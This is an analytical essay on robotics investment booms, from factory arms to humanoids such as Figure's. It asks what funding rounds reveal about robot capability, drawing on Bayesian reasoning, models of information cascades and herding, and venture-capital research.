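# Robotics investment booms and what they have revealed about capability

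## Robotics booms and what counts as a signal of capability

Since about 1980, robotics has had several investment booms, periods of several years in which funding for one kind of robot rose far above its earlier level. The first was for factory arms, followed by home and service robots, driverless cars, and most recently humanoids. The valuation of Figure, a Californian company that builds humanoid robots, rose fifteenfold in nineteen months, from $2.6 billion to $39 billion. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* treats this increase as the centre of the current boom. Like the earlier booms, this one raises the question of what someone who has never seen the robots in person should conclude about what they can do.

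A post-money valuation is the value of a company implied by a funding round, including the new money. Investors who put in a little over $1 billion for roughly 3% of the company set the price of all of it. Anyone who thought the robots were hopeless did not invest, so their view did not affect the price.

Those investors can't have been paying for robots already at work either. *Robots* (2026), by the investment firm Activant Capital, puts Figure's shipments at the time at about 150 robots. FANUC, the largest maker of industrial robots, had more than a million installed and about $5.5 billion in yearly revenue, yet the stock market valued it at about $36 billion, less than Figure. Figure's price rested on expectations. According to 周 (2026), in *390亿美元，全球具身智能顶流Figure的三重泡沫*, a memo to some of the investors assumed 100,000 deployed robots within four years and $9 billion in annual recurring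 revenue, or $90,000 per robot.

### Capability, deployment, viability and appetite

People who read a valuation as news about robots usually run four things together.

Capability is what a robot can do reliably, without human help, in the setting it is meant for. Galbot, a Chinese company, has shown a humanoid returning tennis balls. 周 remarks that a one-minute film of this is not hard to make, but that playing every day on different courts, in different light and against different ball speeds is much harder.

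Deployment means robots in paid, repeated use by customers. Demonstrations and pilots do not count, however much work gets done in them. *State of Robotics* (2026), a yearly survey by the venture capital firm F-Prime, reports that Figure's 2025 pilot at a BMW car plant ran for 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. That is real work, but the company's founder had spoken of a fleet, while BMW described one robot working and another standing by to take over during charging. Fortune (2025) reported the discrepancy while the pilot was under way.

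Robots are commercially viable if, once deployed, they earn more than they cost to build, run and supervise. Investors' appetite is their willingness to keep funding attempts to build such robots.

Digit, a humanoid robot made by Agility Robotics, shows that deployment does not establish economic viability. *AI Is Getting a Body* (Beer, 2026), an investor's essay, describes Digit working eight-hour shifts at a bearing plant in South Carolina since early 2025. In a Georgia warehouse, it has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic boxes for carrying goods). Customers rent the robot, so this counts as deployment, but whether it is viable is much less clear. Agility puts its own cost of running the robot at $10 to $12 an hour. Its investor materials assume a subscription of roughly $8,500 a month and a human labour cost of about $30 an hour. A customer who uses the robot for one eight-hour shift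 on 21 days a month would therefore pay about $50 an hour. To match the cost of human labour, the robot would have to work about 283 hours a month, or 13.5 hours on each of those 21 days, and do as much per hour as a person. Beer discounts Agility's figures because the company published them while preparing to list on the stock market.

Of the four signals, investor appetite is the least closely tied to capability. State of AI, a yearly report on the industry, predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off because the companies lacked product-market fit, meaning enough customers who want the product at its price. Funding roughly doubled instead. The report later concluded that it had merged two questions, whether humanoids would work commercially and whether investors would keep funding the attempt, and that the answers can differ for several years. It still says its doubts about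 deployment may prove right.

Some of the four depend on others. Appetite can exist before any of the other three, but a robot can hardly be viable if nobody deploys it. A company can, however, deploy robots that lack the advertised capability, as long as people step in often enough to rescue them. This is why the intervention rate, how often a human must help or take over per mile, hour or task, matters so much in what follows.

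### When an observation is evidence

A capability signal is an observation that should change one's estimate of present or future capability. How far it should do so depends on its likelihood ratio: how much more probable the observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. The rule is a form of Bayes' theorem:

> posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds one gave the claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds one should give it afterwards. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

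Suppose an observer gives a 20% probability (odds of 1 to 4) to the claim that a company's robots will, within five years, work a full factory shift without human help. The observer then learns that the company has closed a very large funding round. If, to use invented numbers, 60% of the companies that will succeed get such a round and 30% of those that will fail do too, the likelihood ratio is 2. The odds become 1 to 2, and the probability rises to 33%. Now suppose the same company closes the same round in a hot market, a period of unusually abundant venture capital, when 90% of future successes and 75% of future failures get funded. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, and the probability rises only to 23%.

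Most of the disagreement over funding as evidence of capability is about the second percentage in each pair, which is how often this kind of money goes to companies whose robots never work.

The ratio also depends on which claim is being assessed. A $39 billion valuation is overwhelming evidence of investor appetite but much weaker evidence of what the robots can do this year, since an investor may reasonably pay for a small chance of an enormous market (the option value of the bet). The money could also improve capability over the next ten years by funding the necessary engineering. Several funding rounds are not independent signals if later investors were following earlier ones.

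Companies' own publicity has a similar weakness. In June 2026 Figure released a film of four robots at the BMW plant. According to 周's summary of Forbes's reporting, BMW told Forbes that one of the four had done the work, in a test outside regular production, and that no Figure robots were still running there. A company with one working robot can make nearly the same film as a company with four, so the film has a ratio close to 1. BMW's statement is stronger evidence, because a carmaker that relied on a fleet of humanoids would be unlikely to make it.

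State of AI now tracks stronger signals of capability than funding: contract renewals, hours of robot use, intervention rates and maintenance. A customer who renews has tried the robot and loses money if it does not work. If half of the capable companies and one in twenty of the others won renewals, the likelihood ratio would be 10, and a renewal would raise the observer's estimate that a company is capable from 20% to 71%. These numbers are also invented, and a heavy subsidy would make a renewal a weaker signal. Still, it is hard to think of assumptions under which a funding round would be better evidence for an outsider than a renewal.

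### The four waves

| Period | Kind of robot | Main funders | Capability promised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1980s | Industrial arms | Large manufacturers such as General Motors and General Electric; public shareholders; governments | Welding, assembly and inspection in factories with few or no workers |
| 2000–2021 | Home, service and warehouse robots | Venture funds; technology companies such as Amazon, Google and SoftBank; public shareholders | Cleaning and companionship at home; moving and picking goods in warehouses |
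| 2009–2026 | Driverless cars and trucks | Alphabet and the carmakers; venture funds; public shareholders | Driving on public roads with nobody at the wheel |
| Since 2022 | Humanoids and the AI models that control them | Venture funds; technology companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Alibaba; state-backed funds in China | Many kinds of manual work by one machine, first in factories and then in homes |

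The periods overlap because the waves are grouped by type of machine. The waves also differ enormously in size. Andra Keay, who runs an association of robotics companies in Silicon Valley, recalls that robotics had almost no venture industry in 2011. By 2015 Keay was tracking about $1 billion a year in investment worldwide, and now thinks the true figure was probably double that, according to *From Punchline to Platform*, the law firm Foley & Lardner's account of a talk. A single company can now raise more in one round.

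### Who supplies the money

Venture funds invest other people's money in many young companies and expect a few very large successes to pay for the rest. They are supposed to be experts with access to the laboratory and the accounts, but the money in a funding round does not always come from such investors. In Figure's $39 billion round, the term sheet reserved $1.2 billion for two little-known venture firms that, by 周's account, did not have the assets to cover it. They raised their portions of the round through pools set up for this one investment, and one firm accepted as little as $100,000 from a participant. Someone investing that amount probably had not inspected the robots.

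Large companies invest for reasons beyond the return. Nvidia sells the chips on which robot makers train and run their models, so it gains from the whole field's growth even if a given company fails. It joined Figure's 2025 round, and The News International's *Nvidia eyes major investment in Figure AI robotics* (2026) reported talks about another $1 billion. Foley & Lardner estimates that Nvidia's venture arm has invested roughly $2.1 billion in humanoids. The firm also reports that money from companies such as the battery maker CATL, JD.com, Alibaba and Amazon is outpacing traditional venture capital. Some companies fund their own subsidiaries. When the driverless-car company Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, its majority investor was its parent, Alphabet, according to Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026).

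Governments fund research well before there is a product, and later they buy robots, above all for their armed forces. F-Prime attributes the recent growth of defence robotics to government demand. A government order differs from an investment because the buyer wants the robot itself.

Some robot makers go public by merging with a SPAC, a shell company already listed on the stock market, which is a shorter route than a conventional listing. Agility has chosen this route, at about $2.5 billion. Ordinary shareholders then own part of a business whose viability is still uncertain.

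### Why funding totals disagree

Totals for robotics investment in 2025 include $20.4 billion from F-Prime, $27.7 billion from *Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends* (Javaheri, 2026), published by the data company PitchBook, and about $35 billion from *Robotics Funding Rounds by Month* (Keay, 2026). F-Prime also uses PitchBook's data, so the gap between the first two totals comes largely from choices about what to include. F-Prime includes driverless cars but covers only the Americas, Europe and Israel, which leaves out China. Javaheri covers the whole world and has no segment for driverless cars, but has one for defence and security, mostly drones, that received $8 billion.

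Growth in robotics investment can look very different depending on whether driverless cars are included. Driverless cars made up around 70% of robotics investment in 2019 and under 30% in 2023, according to F-Prime's *State of Robotics* (2024). The March 2026 edition shows total investment rising 8%, from $18.9 billion in 2021 to $20.4 billion in 2025. Without them, investment more than doubled over the same period, from $9.3 billion to $19.5 billion.

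Sources also define the category differently. F-Prime's driverless vehicle category covers only those meant for public roads. S&P Global (2026) also includes unmanned boats in its count of private equity investment in American "autonomous vehicles", which stood at $18.27 billion part-way through 2026. A boat maker's $1.75 billion round was the largest deal in that count after Waymo's. A single deal can also make up most of a total. Waymo's round was two-thirds of the $24.2 billion of funding and acquisitions that ION Analytics counted in North American robotics and related AI in the first quarter of 2026.

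Humanoid funding totals have the same problem. For 2025, State of AI gives roughly $3 billion, up from $1.4 billion, and attributes the figure to the IEEE Robotics & Automation Society's *Global Robotics Industry Funding Report 2025*. Foley & Lardner gives $3.7 billion. New Market Pitch, a market-research vendor, gives $3.87 billion, up from $1.24 billion, in *What are the fundraising trends in the humanoid robotics market?* F-Prime reports $6.1 billion because it also counts robot foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on varied data to control robots across many tasks. PitchBook's published segments have no humanoid category, and Javaheri lists Galbot under industrial robotics.

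Announced funding can also exceed the money actually paid. Figure announced more than $1 billion of "committed capital", which is a promise to pay. Tech Times' *Neura Robotics Raises Up to $1.4 Billion* (2026) reported that the German company raised "up to" that sum in June 2026, with the full amount dependent on milestones. By November, *Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises an update from F-Prime, listed Neura as having raised the whole amount. Funding totals can also be too low. About a third of the rounds that Keay (2026) recorded for January 2026 gave no amount, although these rounds were probably small. Counts of venture rounds also leave out companies' internal spending on robots, such as Google's on driverless cars in the early years.

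Investment totals for past years also change. F-Prime's *State of Robotics* (2025) put the 2024 total at $18.6 billion. The next edition put it at $19.9 billion, even after leaving out Cruise, the driverless-car company that General Motors has since shut down. The update that Faisal describes raises the 2025 total to $22.1 billion.

A rise within one data series, counted the same way each year, is still fairly good evidence that investors have become more willing to fund robotics, but weaker evidence that many informed people have changed their minds about robots. In 2025, 29 rounds of more than $150 million supplied about two-thirds of the money in F-Prime's count, and early-stage rounds had been flat for five years. A record total may therefore reflect the judgement of a few dozen groups of investors, many of whom know one another's decisions.

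### The test for each wave

Each wave came with public promises about what the robots would do. These promises can be compared with the record to see whether and when the promised capability arrived, and whether it was the capability that investors had funded.

Arrival here means that the robot is in ordinary use, in the setting its makers promised, without undisclosed human help. A film or a sale is not enough to establish this. The date matters because a forecast that comes true fifteen years late is of little use to anyone who planned around it. The last question is included to avoid treating any useful robot that emerges after a boom as proof that the boom was justified. If investors fund a household helper and the company ends up selling warehouse carts, the funding did not predict the carts, even if they are an excellent business.

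In addition to a list of booms, estimating a likelihood ratio requires data on capabilities that were developed with little funding and on well-funded companies whose robots never worked. Those companies are harder to find because failed companies stop publishing.

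## Why investment might or might not reveal capability

Funding may be a sign of capability because investors can watch the robots fail and telephone the customers before paying. Those who then invest also risk losing money, which people who only praise the company do not. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) suggests that people's actions may be the most credible evidence of what they know.

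Funding could also pool what many people know separately. One investor may understand motors and another may know warehouse customers, but neither could judge a robotics company well alone. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of research, credits the economist Friedrich Hayek with the point that using resources well depends on bringing scattered knowledge together. Suppose eleven investors study a company independently, and each has a 70% chance of judging correctly whether its robots will work. If they all published their findings, the majority would be right 92% of the time, and with enough investors it would almost never be wrong.

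Some evidence suggests that investors differ in skill. *Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) examined more than 100,000 people at American venture firms and found that 5% of them generated 90% of the profits. Fewer than 40% of those who had invested ever had a success. A few people would collect most of the profits even if everyone picked at random, because a few companies produce most of the gains. But education and earlier work experience also predicted results, which is better evidence of skill. If the skill is real, an outsider should learn more from who invested than from how much they invested in total.

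Experience in a particular field may help too. *Strategic Investment in Competitors* (Leccese, 2025) found that venture investors who had already backed one startup in a business area often chose better ones there later, in that the later startups raised more capital and were more likely to win another round. But these are measures of funding, so they would look much the same if other investors had just followed the experienced ones.

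### Option value

Even an investor with perfect access may pay a high price for robots that will probably never work. Suppose a company has a 5% chance of becoming worth $1 trillion, in today's money, and a 95% chance of becoming worth nothing. Its expected value is $50 billion. An investor who buys in at $39 billion, Figure's valuation, has a 95% chance of losing everything but an average return of 28%, which a fund with many such bets can accept.

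A company's valuation is the product of two things an outsider cannot see, the chance of success and the size of the payoff. A valuation of $39 billion fits a 5% chance of $780 billion and a 50% chance of $78 billion equally well. Figure's valuation rose to $39 billion from $2.6 billion. If the expected payoff from success stayed at $780 billion throughout, the implied chance of success rose from one in 300 to one in twenty, which still leaves failure very likely. Alternatively, investors could have raised their estimate of the market fifteenfold without changing their view of the robots.

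Paying in stages makes long shots more attractive still. Suppose a robot costs $100 million to develop, has a 5% chance of working, and would be worth $1 billion to its backers if it did. Paying the whole cost at the start loses $50 million on average. But if the first $10 million is enough to find out whether the robot can work, the backers spend the other $90 million only 5% of the time. Their average cost falls to $14.5 million, against an average return of $50 million. The first payment has option value in the strict sense, because it buys a right to continue with no obligation to do so. This suggests that early rounds should be very weak signals of capability, and that later rounds should be stronger signals if investors do stop funding the failures.

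Uncertainty can attract investment. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) points out that someone choosing which new technology to try should, other things being equal, pick the one whose benefits are most uncertain. For example, one machine might be equally likely to raise or lower a factory's profit by $1 million, and another by $10 million. Keeping either machine whatever the result would gain nothing on average. But an owner who can try a machine for free, and drop it if it lowers profit, gains an average of $500,000 from the first and $5 million from the second. So a surge of investment in humanoids could partly reflect how little anyone knows about them.

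### Information cascades

The eleven investors above published what they had found, but real investors mostly see one another's decisions and have to guess at the reasons. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed in 1992 that this can produce very poor decisions even if everyone is rational. In an information cascade, each person does best to copy those who went before, whatever their own information suggests.

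Suppose investors decide one after another whether to back a robot that has a 50% chance of working. Each investor privately gets a good or bad signal that is right 70% of the time, and anyone undecided tosses a coin.

- The first investor follows the signal.
- The second can work out the first one's signal from the decision. If the first invested and the second also has a good signal, the second invests. If the second has a bad signal, the two signals cancel and the coin decides.
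- If both invested, the third invests even with a bad signal. The first investor certainly had a good signal and the second probably did, so the robot still has a 57% chance of working.
- The fourth learns nothing from the third, who would have invested anyway. The fourth is therefore in the same position and does the same, and so does everyone after.

If the robot works, the chance that the first two both invest is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 59.5%. The chance that both decline, which starts a cascade of refusals, is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 19.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree, their decisions cancel, and the third investor starts afresh. The chance of ending in the wrong cascade is therefore

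> 0.195 ÷ (0.595 + 0.195) = 0.247

or about one in four. The figure is the same for a robot that does not work, except that the wrong cascade is then one in which everybody invests. An investor acting alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching everyone else has improved accuracy only from 70% to 75%. It happens fast, too: after four investors, the chance that a cascade has begun is already about 96%.

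For an outsider, seeing everyone invest has a likelihood ratio of about 3 (59.5 divided by 19.5), whether there are four investors or four hundred. If the first investor is reputed to be slightly better informed, the second copies at once, and the whole boom reflects one investor's opinion. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the ancient Jewish high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept junior judges from deferring to senior ones. In venture rounds, a well-known lead investor tends to commit first and others join.

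Cascades are also fragile. Because later investors add no information, even a public signal weaker than one investor's private knowledge can make people think for themselves again. The 1992 paper gives a farming example from New Mexico, where a new hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share of growers planting it rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later, after the villagers decided that it tasted worse. Refusals can cascade too, so a lack of funding doesn't prove that a robot is no good.

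A serious objection to applying the basic cascade model to investment is that it keeps the price fixed, as *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) notes. Suppose instead that the price can move, and that a share is worth either $200 or nothing, with even odds, so it starts at $100. When the first investor buys, the price rises to $140. A second investor with a bad signal now thinks the share is worth $100 and stays out, while one with a good signal thinks it is worth about $169 and buys. Each decision reveals the investor's signal, so no cascade begins. The economists Avery and Zemsky, whose work the paper describes, found an exception. If nobody knows how well informed the other buyers are, people may mistake a crowd of poorly informed buyers for experts and follow them.

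Robot companies fall somewhere between the two cases. Their price changes with each round, which should help reveal capability. But investors usually decline in private, and outsiders have no easy way to bet against an unlisted company. It is also hard to know how much the other investors know, as with the little-known firms in Figure's $39 billion round. The size of an investment could reveal more than the decision to invest, but companies copy one another on size too. Chahine and Daher's *Do portfolio companies learn from their peers?* found that startups look at how much their most successful peers raised and negotiate larger rounds. The effect was stronger in hot markets, when investors relied more on easily obtained information about peers.

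### Reputational herding

Venture managers also have to consider their own careers. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that career concerns can lead a manager to copy others and ignore good private information.

Their model has two managers, each of whom may or may not be able, and neither they nor their employers know which. Able managers all get the same informative signal about the investment, while the others get only noise. If the first manager invests and the second gets a bad signal, the second risks looking incompetent by declining, because the investment may succeed. If both invest and lose, the employers may conclude that two able people had the same bad luck. The second manager therefore invests despite the bad signal. In a longer line of managers, everyone after the first also invests regardless of their own signal, so the boom reflects only the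 first manager's information.

This excuse works only if able managers tend to make the same mistakes, and Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding depended on this tendency. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that herding generally does not require it. Suppose both managers start out thinking that success is a little more likely than failure. After the first invests, a second manager with a bad signal returns to that starting view, because the two signals cancel. Success still seems more likely, so admitting to a bad signal would probably look like an error later. The manager therefore hides it and invests. This requires only mild optimism at the start, which is common in a hot market.

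Fund managers' career worries can also limit investment. *Venture capital and career concerns*, a dissertation using cash flows from 181 venture funds, argues that managers who need to raise another fund can invest too conservatively, and that they take more risk after early success. Such caution might leave a good kind of robot underfunded before it becomes fashionable. During a boom, the fashionable robot company may be the safe choice for a manager.

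Investors who plan to sell early have another reason to watch other investors. *Herd on the Street*, by Froot, Scharfstein and Stein, presents a model in which investors with short horizons try to learn what other informed traders know, even when that information has nothing to do with the asset's worth. A venture investor counting on a higher price in the next round has a similar reason to study what other investors are willing to fund more closely than how well the robot grips objects.

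None of this shows that a particular boom was caused by herding. Bikhchandani and Sharma distinguish deliberate copying from "spurious herding", in which people act alike because they are reacting to the same public news. A fall in interest rates or a published advance in robot learning could cause this. Records of who bought what, and at what price, rarely show why they bought it.

### Booms and crashes without irrationality

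A crash after a boom looks like proof that investors fooled themselves. In Pástor and Veronesi's model nobody does, and prices crash anyway.

The model begins with a new technology that might raise or lower productivity, and the average guess is no change. A few small firms use it while everyone else watches. If the estimated gain becomes large enough, the whole economy adopts the technology. This is irreversible and, in the main version of the model, costs 10% of the economy's capital. At the start, the chance of economy-wide adoption is only about 2%.

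Good results push up the small firms' share prices because investors expect higher profits. The same results make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology, which changes the risk. While only a few firms use it, its failure would hurt hardly anyone, and investors can protect themselves by holding other shares. Once everyone is about to depend on it, a disappointment would reduce everyone's wealth at the same time, so investors want a higher return and pay less for the same expected profit. The effect on profits is stronger at first and the effect on risk is stronger later, so prices rise and then fall even while the news about the technology remains good.

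Pástor and Veronesi simulated this economy 50,000 times. In the runs that ended with adoption, the ratio of the new firms' market value to their capital rose on average, then dropped by 2.9 over about five years. In the runs without adoption, the ratio drifted down slightly, with no bubble. Investors in the model could not have predicted the fall because they did not know whether the technology would be adopted. Historians see the pattern later because they study the technologies that were adopted.

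The internet boom fits fairly well. The Nasdaq share index quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000 and was back at its 1996 level by October 2002. Its beta, which measures how strongly it moves with the rest of the market, doubled between 1997 and 2002. American productivity growth rose from 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004. A mania could explain the rise and fall in prices more easily than the productivity growth. But Pástor and Veronesi date the adoption of the internet to 2002 largely from the behaviour of the shares themselves, so the shares are not an independent test of that date.

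The model is about listed shares and technologies large enough to affect nearly everyone's wealth. Humanoid robots might become such a technology, but robot vacuum cleaners probably could not have.

### Reverse causation

In Pástor and Veronesi's model, investors learn how good a technology is but do not improve it. In robotics, however, investment pays for engineers, training data and test fleets, so it may create the capability that it seems to predict.

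Suppose investors fund 100 of 200 robot projects at random, and 30 of the funded projects succeed, compared with 10 of the others. Funded projects are then three times as likely to succeed, even though the investors knew nothing about which would work. Someone comparing the two groups later could easily mistake this difference for foresight. Leccese's findings are hard to interpret for the same reason, because venture firms also decide how much support to give each competing startup they own. Their later choices may do better partly because of that support.

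Investment may predict capability because investors spot what is already coming or because their money produces it. The difference may not matter much to someone who only wants to know whether a robot will arrive. It matters a great deal for judging what robots can do now, because newly raised money has not built anything yet. It also matters when funding stops, because somebody else would probably finish a capability that was coming anyway, whereas one that depended on the investors' money might never arrive.

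### A worked update

All these mechanisms affect the two percentages in the likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a boom occurs 80% of the time when a capability is coming and 50% of the time when it is not, and that the observer again starts by giving the capability a 20% chance of coming. The arithmetic is easier to follow with 100 imaginary technologies.

| | Boom | No boom | Total |
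| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability is coming | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Capability is not coming | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

Of the 56 technologies with a boom, 16 are coming, or about 29%. A boom therefore raises the estimate from 20% to 29%, which still leaves the odds at 5 to 2 against. Of the 44 without a boom, only 4 are coming, or 9%, so with these numbers the absence of a boom is stronger evidence than its presence.

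Someone who thinks investors fund nearly everything because of herding and option value might put the second number, the chance of a boom without a capability advance, at 70%. The boom would then raise the estimate only to 22%. Someone who trusts investors' access to information might put it at 20%, and the estimate would rise to 50%. Reverse causation can increase the first number, the chance of a boom with an advance, even if investors have no foresight. Applying the original ratio of the two numbers again for a second group of investors who copied the first would raise the estimate from 29% to 39% without any new information.

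### What the historical record could confirm or refute

| Model | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled knowledge | Promised capabilities arrived more often after booms than without them, especially where experienced investors led | Capabilities arrived about as often without a boom |
| Option value | Most funded companies failed, but a few successes repaid the losses | Over many bets, the successes were too few or too small to repay the losses |
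| Information cascades | Investors followed early backers against their own information, and small pieces of public news ended booms | Investors regularly acted on contrary private information |
| Reputational herding | Managers with careers at risk copied more than people investing their own money | Both groups copied equally |
| Pástor and Veronesi | Robot shares fell while use of the robots spread, after moving more closely with the market | Shares boomed and crashed, and wide adoption never came |
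| Reverse causation | Capability improved after money arrived for unrelated reasons, such as low interest rates, and stalled when it left | Large sums made little difference, or the capability came from poorly funded work |

Most of these models allow for a crash, so a crash alone reveals little about what the robots could do. Their performance during the crash is better evidence. If customers kept buying the robots, and the robots needed less and less human help, the fall in stock prices was poor evidence that the technology had failed. Pástor and Veronesi's explanation does not fit if customers sent the robots back.

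Option value is the hardest of the six to refute. Twenty independent bets, each with a 5% chance of success, will all fail about 36% of the time, so investors could have judged the odds correctly and still seen a long run of robot companies fail.

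## What studies of venture booms and price run-ups found

Robotics has had too few booms to test these explanations statistically. Economists have instead studied thousands of startups from every industry that attracts venture capital, and dozens of steep rises in share prices. Their studies show how companies funded during booms turn out and whether abundant money changes what investors will back, but they don't measure what machines can do.

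### Startups first funded in hot markets

*Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) tested whether investors back worse companies during a boom, as is commonly thought, or riskier ones. Either would produce more failures, but the successes should be smaller if the companies are worse and larger if they are riskier.

They followed 12,285 American startups that received their first early-stage funding between 1985 and 2004, and recorded what had become of each by the end of 2010. They measured how hot the market was by the number of startups that got their first funding in the same quarter. In the table, an IPO (initial public offering) is a company's first sale of shares on the stock market. Citations are references in later patents, a common measure of an invention's influence.

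| | 40 busier quarters | 40 quieter quarters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Startups funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Average first round | $5.9 million | $4.3 million |
| Share that went bankrupt | 32% | 18% |
| Share that had an IPO | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at IPO | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents in the three years after first funding (IPO companies only) | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent (IPO companies only) | 8.4 | 5.5 |

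Differences in industry, or in the state of the stock market when a company listed, could explain some of these gaps. After adjusting for such differences, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf estimated that a startup had a 35% chance of bankruptcy if it was first funded in a fairly busy quarter (the 75th percentile) and a 20% chance if it was first funded in a fairly quiet one (the 25th). Among companies that went public in the same year, those first funded in the busy quarter were worth about $54 million more. Together, the higher bankruptcy risk and higher valuations fit better with investors backing riskier companies in busy quarters than with them backing worse ones.

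Knowing that a company was first funded in a busier quarter is only weak evidence about how it will do. On the table's figures, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2 for later bankruptcy and 0.9 for a later IPO. But each busier quarter produced about 21 future public companies, compared with about 12 for each quieter one, because investors funded more than twice as many startups. During a boom, an outsider might therefore trust each humanoid company a little less but think it more likely that at least one of them will succeed. The extra successes were expensive, since first rounds in a busier quarter totaled about three times as much money.

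The patent result is less striking when counted per startup. For every 100 startups funded in busier quarters, those that reached an IPO filed about 65 patents, compared with about 70 for quieter quarters. The patents from busier quarters attracted more citations. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf counted patents only for companies that went public, so their figures exclude any patents filed by the other 89% of startups.

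The failure result also depends heavily on the internet boom. In the full sample, a doubling in the number of startups funded is associated with a rise of about 9.5 percentage points in the chance of bankruptcy. Excluding startups funded from 1998 to 2000 reduces that rise to about 4 points. The same exclusion hardly changes the effect on value at IPO, which is 16% or 17% per doubling. But that effect falls to about 5% when the sample covers all exits above $50 million, including sales to other companies.

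Selection could explain part of the larger successes too. Outside 1998–2000, a doubling of funding cut a startup's chance of an IPO by about 6 percentage points, from an average of roughly 15%. If the best 9% of a group go public instead of the best 15%, the average company that goes public will look better even if the group has not changed.

### Whether abundant money changed what investors backed

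Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that plentiful money itself leads investors to fund riskier companies, beyond any effect of risky new technologies attracting that money. A radical project usually needs several funding rounds before it earns anything. An investor who expects money to be scarce later may turn down even a promising project, because other investors might not fund the next round. When money is plentiful, this risk shrinks and investors are more willing to back radical projects. Rhodes-Kropf told Mayor, in *Radical innovation needs a 'hot market.' So now what?*, that hot markets fund everything that ordinary ones would, "plus new, more radical things".

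To separate the two explanations, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf needed a source of venture money unrelated to new technology. They used the fundraising of buyout funds, which buy established, profitable companies, often with a lot of debt. Pension funds and university endowments tend to set aside one sum for private equity, which includes both buyout and venture funds. When they increase that sum, venture funds get more money whether or not there is anything new to invest in. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the amount buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier to predict how many startups would get their first funding, then checked whether the predicted part of the variation had the same effects. This method is called instrumental variables.

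If new technology explained the whole pattern, the effects should shrink or vanish in the second column below. Each figure is the change associated with a doubling in the number of startups funded.

| Outcome | All variation in funding | Variation predicted by buyout fundraising |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of bankruptcy | +9.5 points | +10.5 points |
| Value at IPO | +16% | +38% |
| Patents | +16% | +17% |
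| Citations per patent | +11% | +13% |

The effects did not shrink, and Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf write that the predicted variation accentuates their finding. That is clearly true only of value at IPO, because the other three differences are far smaller than the margins of error. When they compared each investor's choices in hot and cold markets, the bankruptcy effect was slightly smaller in the second column.

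The bankruptcy effect stayed almost the same when each investor was compared only with itself. This suggests that foolish newcomers did not make all the bad bets, contrary to a popular explanation of booms. The larger successes seemed to come from experienced investors, whose companies were worth about 18% more at IPO for each doubling of funding, compared with 3% for less experienced investors, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

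The assumption about buyout funds is the weak point, because they may find it easiest to raise money when credit is cheap and share prices are rising, and the same conditions might encourage founders to try riskier ideas two years later. The method also relies on differences between only 80 quarters, which include one enormous boom, and the published tables give no estimates using this method that exclude 1998–2000. In an earlier version, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used hot IPO markets two to three years before as the source of extra money and reached the same conclusion. This is somewhat reassuring, although a hot IPO market could also be a response to promising technology.

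Companies from busier quarters had also raised more money by the time they went public, an average of $51 million against $32 million for the others. The patent estimates adjust for the size of the first round but not for later ones, so some of the extra patents may simply have come from hiring more engineers. This objection applies less to citations per patent. The study makes it fairly likely that abundant money led investors to back more novel companies, but the size of that effect outside the internet boom is much less certain.

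### Venture money and patents

In *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation*, Kortum and Lerner (2000) studied patenting in twenty American industries over three decades. To isolate the effect of money, they used a 1979 change in government policy that led venture funds to raise much more. Because the extra money was not a response to new inventions, a later rise in patenting is better evidence that the money caused it.

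Industries with more venture capital patented more. Venture capital averaged less than 3% of corporate spending on research and development from 1983 to 1992, but Kortum and Lerner estimate that it may have accounted for 8% of industrial innovations in that period. A dollar of venture capital appeared to yield about three times as many patents as a dollar of corporate research. The size of the effect is uncertain, since an earlier draft, *Does Venture Capital Spur Innovation?*, put the share at about 15%. Patent counts could also overstate the effect if venture-backed companies are more likely to patent what they invent. Kortum and Lerner checked this in the draft with other measures of innovation for 530 companies and found similar patterns.

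This is evidence for reverse causation. If investment does affect innovation, withdrawing it should too. Howell, Lerner and colleagues (2020), in *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?*, examined 2.68 million patents that American firms obtained between 1976 and 2017. Venture-backed companies owned fewer than 4% of them, but their patents were 2.9 times as likely as the average patent to be among the 1% most cited.

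In recessions, the number of early-stage venture deals fell by about 30%, while later-stage deals showed no clear change. Early-stage companies' inventions also became more ordinary. Their patents were 2 percentage points more likely than patents without venture backing to reach the top 1% in normal times, but only 1 point more likely in recessions. Later-stage companies showed no such decline.

Howell and colleagues then asked whether good ideas had become rarer or investors had become more cautious. Several of their results point to caution:

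- Companies that patented in both good times and recessions did not become less inventive. The decline came from a change in which companies were patenting.
- Startups that had raised money in the six months before a recession, and so had cash to spend, showed no decline.
- Investors made fewer deals with companies that were new to them, but kept up early-stage support for companies they already owned.
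- Biotechnology's share of venture deals did not rise in recessions and the share of consumer goods did not fall, although a recession should hurt demand for consumer goods far more.

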